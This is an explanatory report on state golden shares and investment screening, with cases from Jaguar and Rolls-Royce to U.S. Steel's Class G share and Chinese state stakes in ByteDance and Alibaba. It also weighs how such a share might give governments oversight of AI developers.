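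Ridley ended that protection on 31 October 1989. He told MPs that uncertainty about his intentions was distorting the bidding, and that he would agree to lift the limit if 75% of Jaguar's shareholders voted for it. Hansard's *Jaguar plc* shows that he informed Egan at 11.45 that morning, less than four hours before the announcement. Ford agreed to buy the whole company within days.

Ridley did not ask Ford for any promises about factories, research or jobs, before or after he waived the golden share. The opposition thought he had wasted his leverage. In the debate (Hansard, 1989), he replied that the share would expire in fourteen months anyway, so any bidder could wait. He also said that it had never given the government control over the location of plants, research or new models.

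He was right on both points, although waiting was also a risk for Ford, because General Motors might have reached a deal first. Labour's trade spokesman, Bryan Gould, had written to Ridley that prolonging the uncertainty might be a mistake. The comparison with Britoil suggests that a share without an end date gives ministers more bargaining power. Ford later spent billions on Jaguar, ended car assembly at its Coventry factory in 2005 and sold the company to India's Tata Motors in 2008.

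### The share in Rolls-Royce

Britain kept its golden shares in defence companies. Hult lists BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and two dockyards run by Babcock. Rolls-Royce makes aircraft engines and the nuclear reactors that power British submarines. Its *Articles of Association* define the government's special share unusually carefully.

The company needs the minister's written consent to wind itself up or to dispose of a "material part" of its submarine reactor business or of the whole group. A part is material if it accounts for at least 25% of net assets or of average profits over three years, or if the buyer pays at least 25% of net asset value. Connected sales count together, so the directors cannot avoid the rule by splitting up a sale. Issuing new shares that give an outside investor control of a subsidiary also counts as a disposal.

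The company also needs the minister's consent to change certain other articles, including those that limit foreign shareholdings and require some directors to be British. The minister may attend and speak at shareholders' meetings but not vote, and may sell the share back at face value at any time. The company may change a definition in the articles unless the minister objects within twenty working days.

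No minister is known to have refused consent under the share. Its clearest effect has been on who could invest. Hansard (1989) records that British Aerospace, which was under a similar limit, asked in 1985 for permission to have more foreign shareholders. The government raised the limit for both companies in August 1989, after reaching an agreement with the European Commission. This four-year wait meets the test of constraint, though nobody has published an estimate of its cost. BAE Systems' 2012 merger talks with EADS, the owner of Airbus, failed mainly because of objections from the German government, which had no golden share in BAE.

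### The European Court's tests

European Union law forbids member states to restrict the movement of capital between them without a good reason. The European Commission took several governments to the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that golden shares discouraged investors in other countries from buying into privatised companies. The Court agreed in most cases, beginning with a set of judgments in 2002. It accepted that governments could protect energy supplies and other vital services, but it did not let them keep whatever powers they wanted.

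The Court decided a French case and a Belgian one on 4 June 2002, and the contrast between them shows which state powers it would accept. A French decree required investors in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine to get the economy minister's approval before their holding passed 10%, 20% or a third. The government could also oppose sales of certain subsidiaries. The Court agreed that France could try to secure its oil supply in a crisis, but objected that the decree did not say when the minister would approve or refuse. Investors therefore could not predict the decision, and a judge would have had little basis for reviewing it.

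Belgium held shares in two gas companies, one of which owned the national pipelines. The companies had to tell the energy minister before selling the pipelines, pledging them as security or changing their use. They did not need prior approval, but the minister could object. Two government representatives also sat on each board and could ask the minister to overturn a decision that conflicted with the country's energy policy.

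The Court upheld the Belgian shares for several reasons. The companies were free to act unless the minister intervened within short, fixed deadlines. The minister could intervene only in decisions about strategic assets, and only if energy policy was at risk. The minister also had to give written reasons, which the companies could challenge in court.

In 2003 Britain lost the case over its golden share in BAA, the owner of Heathrow airport. BAA's articles capped any holding at 15%. The government argued that this was ordinary company law because any private company could write such a rule. The Court rejected the argument because a state had put the rule there, and Britain gave up the share. Three years later a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA for about £10 billion. Britain kept its golden shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems because the EU treaties leave governments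 much more freedom over arms production.

The Volkswagen case of 2007 concerned a German law of 1960 rather than a special share. The law capped each shareholder at 20% of the votes and required more than 80% for major decisions. It also let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony, which owned about a fifth of the company, each appoint two members of the supervisory board. Together, these rules gave Lower Saxony a veto and ensured that no buyer could outvote it. Germany said that the law protected workers, but the Court found that Germany had not explained why that aim required these rules. Germany repealed the voting cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% threshold. The Commission sued again and lost in 2013, so Lower Saxony can still block major decisions with its fifth of the votes.

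### From single companies to screening laws

European governments then turned to laws that cover every company in a sensitive sector. In 2012, Italy replaced its golden shares with a "golden power" to block or put conditions on deals in fields such as defence, energy and telecommunications. An EU regulation of 2019 set common standards for screening foreign investment, and in December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to make screening compulsory in every member state for technologies including AI. Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, requires buyers to notify the government of deals in seventeen sectors, including AI.

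A screening law has the advantage of covering companies that the state never owned and companies whose importance it did not foresee. But it can be as unpredictable as the French decree. Norman (2026), in *Government intervenes on foreign takeover bids for UK defence*, reported that Britain's screening unit had "called in" 24 proposed foreign bids. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* finds it uncertain which capabilities the government will insist on keeping under British control.

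Italy has also used its power on a deal between two Italian banks. In April 2025 the government put conditions on UniCredit's bid for its rival Banco BPM, including that UniCredit end most of its business in Russia and limit its cuts to lending. That July a court applied the kind of review the European Court wanted and struck down some of the conditions, but the ruling came too late to save the bid. UniCredit withdrew within two weeks, blaming the uncertainty.

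### Israel Chemicals and the shipping company ZIM

Israel kept a golden share when it privatised Israel Chemicals (ICL), which extracts potash, a fertiliser ingredient, from the Dead Sea. Canada's Potash Corp owned about 14% of the company and needed state approval to buy more. It first asked to raise its stake to as much as 25%, as Reuters' *Potash Corp seeks permission to raise ICL stake* reported, and later discussed a full merger.

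The talks seemed to be making progress until a new government took office in March 2013. On 10 April the new finance minister, Yair Lapid, said he would not approve any merger. The golden share made his approval essential, according to Globes' *Lapid might have prevented Israel Chemicals layoffs*. He argued that natural resources were "a public asset", according to Jerusalem Post's *Canada's Potash drops Israel Chemicals bid*, and workers' committees also opposed the sale. Potash Corp gave up before the end of the month. Globes' *Potash Corp abandons Israel Chemicals deal* says Lapid's statement had "effectively ended any chance" of a merger.

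This is fairly strong evidence that the golden share acted as a constraint, because a willing buyer withdrew within weeks of the refusal. It isn't conclusive, since Ynetnews notes that Potash Corp never made a formal bid and that commodity markets were uncertain. That July a Russian producer left a cartel that had supported potash prices, and fertiliser shares fell around the world. Israel Chemicals' shareholders would have been better off selling in April, and Potash Corp probably benefited from the refusal.

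In February 2026 the German shipping line Hapag-Lloyd and the Israeli investment fund FIMI agreed to buy ZIM, Israel's main container line, for about $4.2 billion. Because the state had a golden share in ZIM, the buyers planned to split the company. Hapag-Lloyd would take the international business, and FIMI would run a smaller Israeli company, with at least sixteen ships, to carry out the duties attached to the share.

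The finance ministry opposed this plan in September. Globes' *Treasury opposes ZIM deal* (2026) reports the ministry's objections that the new company would depend on Hapag-Lloyd, that FIMI would invest none of its own money at the start, and that the governments of Qatar and Saudi Arabia together owned more than a fifth of Hapag-Lloyd. The ministry also worried that the state had defined its "vital interests" in ZIM too narrowly, since a buyer could have met every listed duty and still left Israel with a weak shipping line. It asked for a review of what the golden share covers.

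The government ended its review of the plan days later, but Globes' *Can the ZIM deal be salvaged?* (2026) reported on 1 October that the buyers could submit a new plan and had until June 2027 to complete the deal. The golden share had already delayed a sale that ZIM's shareholders had approved by a large majority.

### Boeing and Embraer

Brazil privatised the aircraft maker Embraer in 1994 and kept a share with vetoes over a change of control, the company's name, its military programmes and the transfer of military technology. When news of talks with Boeing broke in December 2017, President Michel Temer said his government would not let control of Embraer go abroad. The companies then designed a narrower deal. Boeing would pay $4.2 billion for 80% of a new company making Embraer's passenger jets, and Embraer would keep its military and business aircraft.

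Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in January 2019, at first worried that Boeing might eventually own all of the new company. Within ten days his government announced that it would not use its veto. Brazil probably still gained something from its golden share, because Boeing had strong commercial reasons to want all of Embraer but settled for part of it.

Boeing withdrew in April 2020, when its 737 MAX was grounded and the pandemic had cut airlines' orders for new aircraft. It said Embraer had not met the conditions of the deal. Embraer said Boeing had invented excuses, and Boeing agreed in 2024 to pay it $150 million after arbitration. By late 2025 Embraer had a record order book of more than $31 billion. The government had approved the sale of Embraer's passenger jet business, which remained Brazilian because Boeing ran into trouble.

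### Effects on takeovers and share prices

The best evidence that golden shares stop takeovers comes from the twelve regional electricity companies of England and Wales, whose golden shares all expired on 31 March 1995. Britain sold the companies in December 1990, and none was taken over while the golden shares were in force. By the spring of 1997 eleven had been taken over, seven of them by American companies.

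The timing of the bids is hard to explain without the golden shares, but it makes their long-term effect look larger than it was, since some bidders had been waiting for the shares to expire. Bidders were also attracted because the companies were cheap relative to their profits. Ministers still had other powers, and in 1996 they used ordinary merger law to stop Britain's two main electricity generators from buying two of the companies.

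There is less evidence about how golden shares affect company value. The economists Bernardo Bortolotti and Mara Faccio followed 141 privatised companies in developed countries from 1996 to 2000. In 2000, governments still controlled 62.4% of them through large stakes or special powers such as golden shares. These companies' ratio of market value to book value nevertheless moved towards that of comparable companies that had never been privatised. That makes a large, lasting loss of value from state control unlikely, but the average covers ordinary stakes as well as golden shares. Governments also often choose to keep control of companies with secure markets, which investors like.

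Single events have had larger effects. Israel Chemicals lost NIS 4.8 billion in market value in the two days after Lapid's refusal, according to Globes' *NIS 4.8b wiped off Israel Chemicals' value in 2 days*. Much of that was probably the bid premium investors had expected, so the loss reflects the cost of the refusal more than the everyday cost of the golden share.

A veto can also benefit shareholders financially. In June 2010 Portugal used its special rights in Portugal Telecom to block the company's sale of its stake in the Brazilian mobile operator Vivo to Spain's Telefónica for €7.15 billion. About 74% of the votes at a shareholders' meeting had favoured the sale. The European Court of Justice ruled eight days after the veto that the special rights were illegal. By the end of July Telefónica had raised its offer by €350 million to €7.5 billion, and Portugal had dropped its objection.

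### Owners and daily conduct

Almost all these disputes concerned who would own a company. Golden shares have had much less influence on how companies were run from day to day. In May 2020 Rolls-Royce announced that it would cut at least 9,000 of its 52,000 jobs, and the government's special share gave it no say in the decision. At Britoil, ministers could bargain with BP over jobs only because BP wanted to buy the company, and they lost that leverage once BP had bought it and the share was gone.

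When the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský's EP Group bought Royal Mail in 2025, the government took a golden share that protects the location of its headquarters and tax residence. The buyer also made legally binding promises about its workforce and its duty to deliver throughout the country, according to UK Government Investments, the body that manages the state's holdings. But the £21 million fine that Royal Mail received that October for delivering letters late came from the postal regulator, Ofcom.

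The 1960 Volkswagen law comes closer to having a lasting influence on a company's conduct. Under a part of the law that the Commission did not challenge, the supervisory board needs a two-thirds majority to build or move a factory. Workers' representatives hold half the seats, so they can block either decision. Volkswagen first ended car production at a German plant in December 2025, in Dresden. The law did not prevent job cuts, however, and a year earlier the company had agreed with its union to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030.

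The Belgian gas shares came closest to the kind of supervision an AI developer would need. Government representatives sat in the boardroom, saw decisions as the directors made them, and could refer a bad one to the minister within days. A share modelled on the one in Rolls-Royce would let a government stop a developer from selling a quarter of its business, but not from releasing a dangerous model. It might not stop a developer from licensing its best model to a foreign army either, because a licence need not involve selling any assets. The drafters of a share in an AI developer would have to list releases and licences among the decisions a minister could overrule, and the minister would need staff able to judge a model before the deadline for overruling a decision.

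## The American golden share in U.S. Steel

The United States obtained its first golden share in June 2025, from U.S. Steel. European governments had written golden shares into companies they were selling, but the United States had never owned U.S. Steel. It could demand the share because a Japanese company needed the president's permission to buy U.S. Steel.

### How the blocked takeover went through

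In December 2023 Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for U.S. Steel, 40% above the market price. Cleveland-Cliffs, an American rival, had offered $35 that summer. Shareholders approved the sale in April 2024, but the United Steelworkers union opposed it, and so did both parties' presidential candidates, who wanted votes in U.S. Steel's home state of Pennsylvania.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Its members could not agree on conditions that would make Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel safe, so they left the decision to President Biden, who blocked it on 3 January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review that April. His order of 13 June (The White House, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*) keeps Biden's ban but exempts the companies as long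 as they obey a national security agreement. The companies signed it the same day, according to U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025), and Nippon Steel completed the purchase on 18 June.

Biden's ban gave the government a strong bargaining position before it held its golden share. In 2024 Nippon Steel had promised to invest about $2.7 billion in U.S. Steel's plants. In the agreement it promised about $11 billion by 2028, because the government could still stop the deal.

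News reports also give a figure of about $14 billion, which is the price of the company and is separate from the promised investment. The final price was $14.2 billion, and the $14.9 billion in some reports includes U.S. Steel's debt. Argus' *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) puts the investment at $10.8 billion, with the largest sums going to Gary Works in Indiana ($3.1 billion), Big River in Arkansas ($3 billion) and Mon Valley Works near Pittsburgh ($2.4 billion). Another $1 billion pays for the first stage of a new mill that will not be complete until after 2028.

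### The terms of the Class G share

The government holds a single share of Class G preferred stock. It pays no dividend, and the government cannot transfer it. Nippon Steel's *[Update to Disclosed Matters] Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) sets out the rights that come with it. The holder appoints one independent director to a board of up to nine. U.S. Steel also needs the president's consent to:

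- cut the promised investment
- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- move its legal home, production or jobs out of the United States
- buy a significant American competitor
- close or idle an existing American plant, except for ordinary temporary idling

Some of these protections expire. According to Argus, Nippon Steel agreed not to close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other plant before 18 June 2035. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has described the share as perpetual, but it will protect much less after those dates. Argus also lists limits with little obvious connection to national security, such as a rule against cutting spot prices below 85% of a six-month average.

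The agreement gives the government more insight into the company than presidentially appointed directors did at Comsat or Fannie Mae. A Government Security Committee of three independent directors checks whether the company is complying and reports to both the board and the government. U.S. Steel cannot reduce its American production capacity without the committee's approval.

U.S. Steel wrote the golden share into its certificate of incorporation. Delaware law gives the holders of a class of shares a vote on any amendment that would harm their rights, so Nippon Steel, which owns all the ordinary shares, cannot delete the clause on its own.

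The certificate requires the company to get written consent from Donald J. Trump, or someone he designates, while he is president. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The White House told reporters that the share belongs to "whoever the president is", but PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news site, points out that the wording is specific to Trump. His successors could still exert influence, because they appoint the secretaries who run both departments.

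### Granite City, September 2025

Granite City Works, just outside St. Louis, makes sheet steel for cars, pipes, containers and buildings. U.S. Steel idled one of its two blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023, after which the plant rolled steel slabs from elsewhere. In early September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, the company told the plant's roughly 800 workers that it would stop processing slabs there in November. It planned to move the work to Mon Valley and Gary.

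U.S. Steel promised not to lay off the workers or cut their pay until at least 2027, when the agreement's protection for the plant runs out. The company would have paid them even though the plant had nothing to process. Lutnick called this "nonsense" in a television interview.

According to *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), Lutnick told U.S. Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt, by telephone that he would not allow the plant to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. On 19 September the company reversed its decision and said it would supply slabs to Granite City "indefinitely". It said it had found a solution but did not explain it.

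Others also claimed credit. Fox 32 Chicago's *US Steel changes course and will keep processing raw steel* reports that the union had planned a rally, lobbied politicians and accused U.S. Steel of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments. Nikki Budzinski, the local Democratic congresswoman, credited public pressure. U.S. Steel said it had complied with the agreement throughout.

### A veto or a threat

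Accounts differ on whether the government used its veto. Adnkronos' *U.S. Invokes "Golden Share Authority" over U.S. Steel* (2025), a report from Japan's Jiji Press, calls the episode the first confirmed exercise of the power, and the *Harvard Law Review* also describes it as a veto. But the White House said it blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", in a statement quoted in WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). No written refusal of consent has become public. The White House had an incentive to claim a formal veto, so its more modest account is probably the accurate one.

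A formal refusal would have forced U.S. Steel to accept or dispute that the clause covered its plan. The company could have argued that a plant with 800 people on its payroll was not closed, or that the plan was ordinary temporary idling. The clause in the Northmark example had a similar gap. Because U.S. Steel backed down after a phone call, nobody knows whether these arguments would have succeeded.

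Burritt might have given in to a threat from Lutnick even without the golden share. Lutnick's department runs the investigations behind America's steel tariffs, which benefit U.S. Steel and which Trump had doubled to 50% that June.

Even so, the share probably mattered. The government had no veto when U.S. Steel idled the last furnace in 2023. In 2025 the company announced a similar step but abandoned it within about two weeks of Lutnick learning of it. The reversal therefore passes the test of constraint, although it may have cost U.S. Steel little. The company had meant to pay the workers anyway, so it gave up only the savings from rolling the steel elsewhere. Better evidence may come after 18 June 2027, when the company will be free to close the plant.

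### The restarted furnace and the 2026 contract

In December 2025 U.S. Steel decided to restart one of Granite City's blast furnaces. On 30 March 2026 the company announced that the furnace was producing steel again and that the company had hired about 400 people to run it (U.S. Steel, 2026). It attributed the restart to customer demand and called it part of ordinary business planning.

This explanation is plausible, because the golden share lets the president refuse a closure but not order a furnace to restart. Tariffs had also made imported steel more expensive, which would have raised demand for American steel. But the company had reasons to please the administration too, since a company that knows the government wants a plant open can ask for something in return. When U.S. Steel (2025) announced the decision, Burritt said he looked forward to discussing "support for Granite City Works"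 with elected officials, among others.

Trump filled the government's seat on the board only after the Granite City dispute. His *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), dated 20 November, appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as director and gave the power of consent to William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department.

Granite City remains the only publicly known case in which the government has relied on the share. The next dispute that might have involved it was over the union contract, which came up for renewal in the summer of 2026. According to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg Law article, the union did not need to bargain for protection against jobs going overseas, because the president could already veto such moves. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor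 at Indiana University, thought the share gave the union leverage on subjects that are normally hard to bargain over.

The share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to its own non-union plants in America, which was the union's main fear when it opposed the takeover. Lee Adler, who teaches labour relations at Cornell, said the constraints on the company were "operative" and "significant", so it had to calculate more carefully what it could offer. Labour specialists thought a company less free to change its investment plans might be more cautious about wages and healthcare. If they are right, workers may have received lower pay in exchange for some of their job security.

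By 19 November, U.S. Steel and the United Steelworkers had a tentative agreement covering more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). It includes $4.5 billion of investment at union plants, some of which may overlap with what Nippon Steel promised in 2025. Seattle DJC's *US Steel approves plan for $3B mill* reports that U.S. Steel's board had approved nearly $3 billion for a new hot strip mill at Mon Valley a month earlier. That is more than the $2.4 billion planned for the whole of Mon Valley, so Nippon Steel seems to be keeping its promise there. Its investment promises have not yet been tested by a slump in steel prices, which could make it want to spend less.

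### Section 721 and the Ralls case

The legal basis for the golden share is Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows CFIUS to review foreign acquisitions and the president to block those that threaten national security. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the golden share "stands on solid legal ground".

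The article first argues that the statute bars courts from reviewing the president's finding that a takeover threatens national security, and lets him consider any factor he thinks appropriate. Courts can review the terms of a security agreement, which must resolve the danger the deal poses. But the government defines that danger, so it can also shape the standard judges would use to test the terms.

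The only binding court decision on the limits of Section 721 is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*, from 2014. Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The appeals court would not question his judgment about security, but it held that the government must tell a company about its decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. According to the *Harvard Law Review* article, there is no sign that the government denied Nippon Steel these rights, and a new hearing could cure any such failure. The article also identifies no term that violates a constitutional right the courts have extended to companies.

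This argument is a persuasive reason to expect the share to survive a lawsuit, since Nippon Steel agreed to the terms and would be suing to undo the agreement that lets it own U.S. Steel. But it also implies that a president can demand almost anything from a foreign buyer, including a minimum price for steel, by calling the demand a matter of security. David Plotinsky, who used to lead the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it is "not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews". Other stakes the administration has taken, such as the one in the chipmaker Intel, rest on different laws.

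### How strong the penalties are

A footnote in the *Harvard Law Review* article quotes the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who considers the government's enforcement options "relatively weak". The article itself says only that the rights are enforceable. The law lets CFIUS fine a company that breaks an agreement, negotiate a plan to fix the breach, or seek a court order. The largest fine it had announced by 2024 was $60 million, against the mobile operator T-Mobile. A fine of that size would not deter a company that could save $1 billion by cancelling a mill.

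The heaviest penalty is a forced sale. Trump's order permits the takeover only while the companies comply, so in theory a serious breach would let the government make Nippon Steel sell. After several years of new mills and shared technology, a forced sale could hurt the workers the agreement protects, so managers in Tokyo might doubt that any president would order one. Prosecutors had the same credibility problem with Boeing. The threat of a court order to keep a plant open would be more credible, but to get one the government would have to persuade a judge that the company had broken a clause full of exceptions.

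The government did not need any of these penalties at Granite City, so Danzman may be right about the formal remedies and still underestimate how much a steelmaker depends on the government's goodwill.

### Why the law would not reach an American AI developer

Section 721 applies only when a foreign person acquires or invests in an American business. The president could not use it to demand a golden share from a frontier AI developer that had only American owners or raised money only in the United States, however dangerous its models were. He would need a new law or the company's voluntary agreement.

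Developers raise money abroad. Japan's SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, have both invested in OpenAI. If CFIUS reviewed such an investment, it could attach conditions, but these would have to address a risk the investment creates, such as a foreign government gaining access to secret research. A duty to test models before release would address a risk that exists whoever owns the shares. A president who reads "national security" broadly might demand testing anyway, and the *Harvard Law Review* article suggests that judges would hesitate to stop him.

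The government would also have less leverage over an AI developer. U.S. Steel's shareholders stood to lose the whole takeover premium if the president blocked the deal. An AI developer seeking $5 billion from a foreign fund could turn to American investors instead, and probably would rather than give the president a permanent veto over its products.

### Flexibility and the sitting president's politics

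One of the *Harvard Law Review* article's two policy grounds for golden shares is that the share obliges the company to act loyally towards the government as a stockholder. This overstates what a veto does, because a share with no claim on profits gives directors little to be loyal to. The government can refuse a closure, but the directors can still look for lawful ways around the refusal.

The other ground, flexibility, is stronger. An ordinary security agreement contains fixed rules. If it banned all closures until 2035, U.S. Steel might have to run an obsolete mill at a loss for years. With a golden share, the company can show the government its figures and ask for consent to close the mill, and the government can agree in exchange for investment elsewhere. According to the article, golden shares suit deals of moderate risk, because the most dangerous deals need an outright ban and the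 prospect of a veto might scare off harmless ones.

The same flexibility lets a president decide for political reasons. The certificate sets no criteria for refusing consent, and he has no deadline and need not publish his reasons. The European Court of Justice struck down a French power over an oil company for similar vagueness. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) mocks the arrangement as personal power for Trump over strategic decisions. Velazquez said that the share would give workers significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president, but called it "a wild card" under any other.

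Granite City is not clear evidence of partisan favouritism, because the plant is in Illinois, which Trump lost in 2024, and its Democratic congresswoman celebrated the result. But Lutnick publicly complained that paying people not to work was nonsense, which is an argument about jobs, not defence. A president who can stop closures also gets blamed for those he allows. *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* (Noah, 2026) argued that the share had put Trump in a difficult position as the elections approached.

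The government could keep most of the flexibility and reduce this danger by setting a deadline for each decision, publishing its reasons and letting the company appeal to a court. These limits would matter more for an AI developer than for a steelmaker. A president with an unrestricted veto over new models could block one because it was unsafe or because he disliked its answers about him, and without published reasons the public could not tell which was the case.

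## State shares in Chinese and Russian internet companies

Chinese state funds hold small stakes with special rights in units of several internet groups, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At one Chinese internet company, a director chosen by the state has a formal say over what the company publishes. Russia has a similar arrangement at the search company Yandex. These groups now train large AI models, so the arrangements are the closest existing precedent for a state share in an AI developer. If such a share carried an unrestricted veto over AI models, a president could use it to suppress answers he dislikes.

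### Special management shares

China's leaders took up the idea of "special management shares" in 2013 as a way to reduce state ownership. The state would give up its majority holding in some companies and keep a small stake with extra rights. Since 2015 it has mostly done the opposite, buying stakes of about 1% in private news and content companies. In 2016 the media regulator advised state bodies taking such stakes to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023).

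Special state rights are harder to find in Chinese companies than in Britain, where golden shares were a separate class written into public articles of association. Sayari (2026), a corporate data company, notes that nothing in a Chinese company's official record identifies a stake that carries such rights. Outsiders have to infer it from clues, such as a holding of about 1% or a new director with no previous link to the company.

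### One director in three at ByteDance's Chinese unit

In April 2021 Beijing ByteDance Technology, the group's main Chinese subsidiary, sold a 1% stake to a company owned by three state bodies. One of them was a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator (Yang and Goh 2021). The price of 2 million yuan, or about $300,000, valued the subsidiary at about $30 million. Investors valued the whole group at well over $100 billion at the time, so the state is unlikely to have bought the stake for the financial return.

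The Financial Times obtained the subsidiary's bylaws, and The Irish Times reprinted its account. The bylaws let the state's holding company nominate one of three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu could vote on strategy, investment, mergers, profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives, though the other two directors could outvote him on some of these issues.

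His powers over content were much stronger. The company needed his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor in chief, in effect its head censor. He could also chair a content safety committee or choose its chair, and the board had to meet whenever he proposed it.

The state's stake is in a subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance, not in the parent, ByteDance Ltd., which raises money from investors. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of companies that hold internet licences, so groups with foreign investors usually put their licences in a domestic company and control it by contract. Beijing ByteDance held licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. ByteDance said the subsidiary had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". A similar share in an AI group might give the state a say over the group's Chinese chatbot but not over the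 research company that trains the model.

### Alibaba, Tencent and the choice of shareholder

Weibo, a social network similar to X, had accepted a state investor a year before ByteDance. Weibo disclosed to American regulators that the investor could appoint one of three directors at its Chinese unit, according to NDTV. In January 2023 a vehicle of the CAC's fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology. People involved told the Financial Times that the aim was tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. The subsidiary appointed a director named Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* (2023) reports two such purchases at Alibaba within four months.

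Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, was discussing a government stake in one of its main Chinese subsidiaries at the same time. It wanted a government body from Shenzhen, its home city, to hold the shares instead of the CAC's fund in Beijing. Executives at the video site Bilibili were pushing for a holder from Shanghai. Hult later listed Tencent among the groups in which the state had reportedly taken a stake. The companies' concern about who held the shares suggests that the shares were more than a formality.

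### What 1% adds to the state's other powers

Chinese regulators could constrain these companies long before the state owned shares in them. In April 2018, three years before ByteDance had a state shareholder, the broadcasting regulator made it permanently close its popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

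The Chinese state also influences companies by means other than shareholding. Research by Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt, summarised in Stanford Law School's *China's new way to control its biggest companies*, found that the proportion of listed Chinese companies whose charters give a formal role to a Communist Party committee rose from 6% in 2018 to about 37% a few years later. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the CAC. Cheng (2025) finds that local governments often rely more on financial support than on orders to bring AI companies into line with Beijing's aims.

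A share could still give the state more information, because a director can read the board papers before the company makes a decision, while a regulator usually learns of it afterward. Wu, however, saw only matters that came before the subsidiary's board.

It could also add a formal channel. Wu's veto lets officials quietly block the appointment of an editor in chief under a written rule, rather than having to press the company to remove that person afterward. Similarly, Belgium's representatives in the gas companies could refer a decision to the minister before it took effect.

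A state shareholder also signals to a company's staff and to other officials that the state is watching. That signal can hurt the company's business abroad. In 2022 ByteDance changed the subsidiary's name to Douyin Information Service, partly to distance Wu from its products in other countries.

Weibo's experience suggests that the state-appointed director has limited influence over censorship. The CAC fined Weibo 44 times for content violations between January and November 2021, a total of 14.3 million yuan, even though the state had bought its stake the year before. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these platforms deleted more after the state bought in. A researcher could try, because the state bought its stakes in different years: 2020 at Weibo, 2021 at ByteDance, 2022 at the video app Kuaishou and 2023 at Alibaba. If deletions on each platform jumped in the year the state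 bought its stake there, but not in the years it bought the others, the share would be the most likely cause.

### The share as protection

In Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang sets out the argument that companies gain from these shares. With a state representative inside the company, the two sides can settle disagreements internally, and investors face fewer sudden penalties. Her example is the ride-hailing company Didi. The CAC advised Didi to complete a cybersecurity review before listing in New York, but the company went ahead in June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. The CAC announced an investigation within days, and Didi eventually had to leave the exchange. A state director might have made clear to Didi how serious the advice was.

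But Didi already knew what the regulator wanted and took the risk. Zhang also discusses Full Truck Alliance, a freight platform that came under a cybersecurity review in July 2021 even though a state internet fund had invested in it. Weibo was also fined despite the state's stake in it. The state does not seem to have promised these companies anything in return for the shares.

The timing of these stakes makes the argument that they protect companies look stronger than it is. By January 2023, Beijing was easing its two-year crackdown on technology companies because the economy was weak, while also taking more of these stakes. An Alibaba manager might have concluded that selling a 1% stake had led the government to relent, when it wanted to do so anyway. The stakes can also be both a form of protection and a means of control, since a company with little choice may accept more control to avoid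 something worse.

### What studies of state investors found

*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) tests whether Chinese investment firms want the state's money. In a 2019 experiment with Zero2IPO, a company that matches fund managers with investors, 688 managers each rated 20 hypothetical investor profiles in which details such as size, location and government ties varied at random. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

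On average, the fund managers disliked investors with government ties. Stanford SCCEI's summary *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* reports that they would give up nearly $70 million in investment to avoid such investors. The best-performing private firms disliked them most. Managers objected most strongly to central government agencies and were neutral or slightly positive about local ones, which can help with permits and taxes. In a later survey, they named political interference in decisions as the main drawback.

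This is the best available evidence on whether private firms value a state shareholder, because random variation separates the government tie from the investor's other traits. It also fits the behaviour of Tencent and Bilibili, which both wanted a local holder. But the managers were choosing investors for their funds and did not have to consider special shares or censors. ByteDance did not need the 2 million yuan, so it got the interference with little of the benefit.

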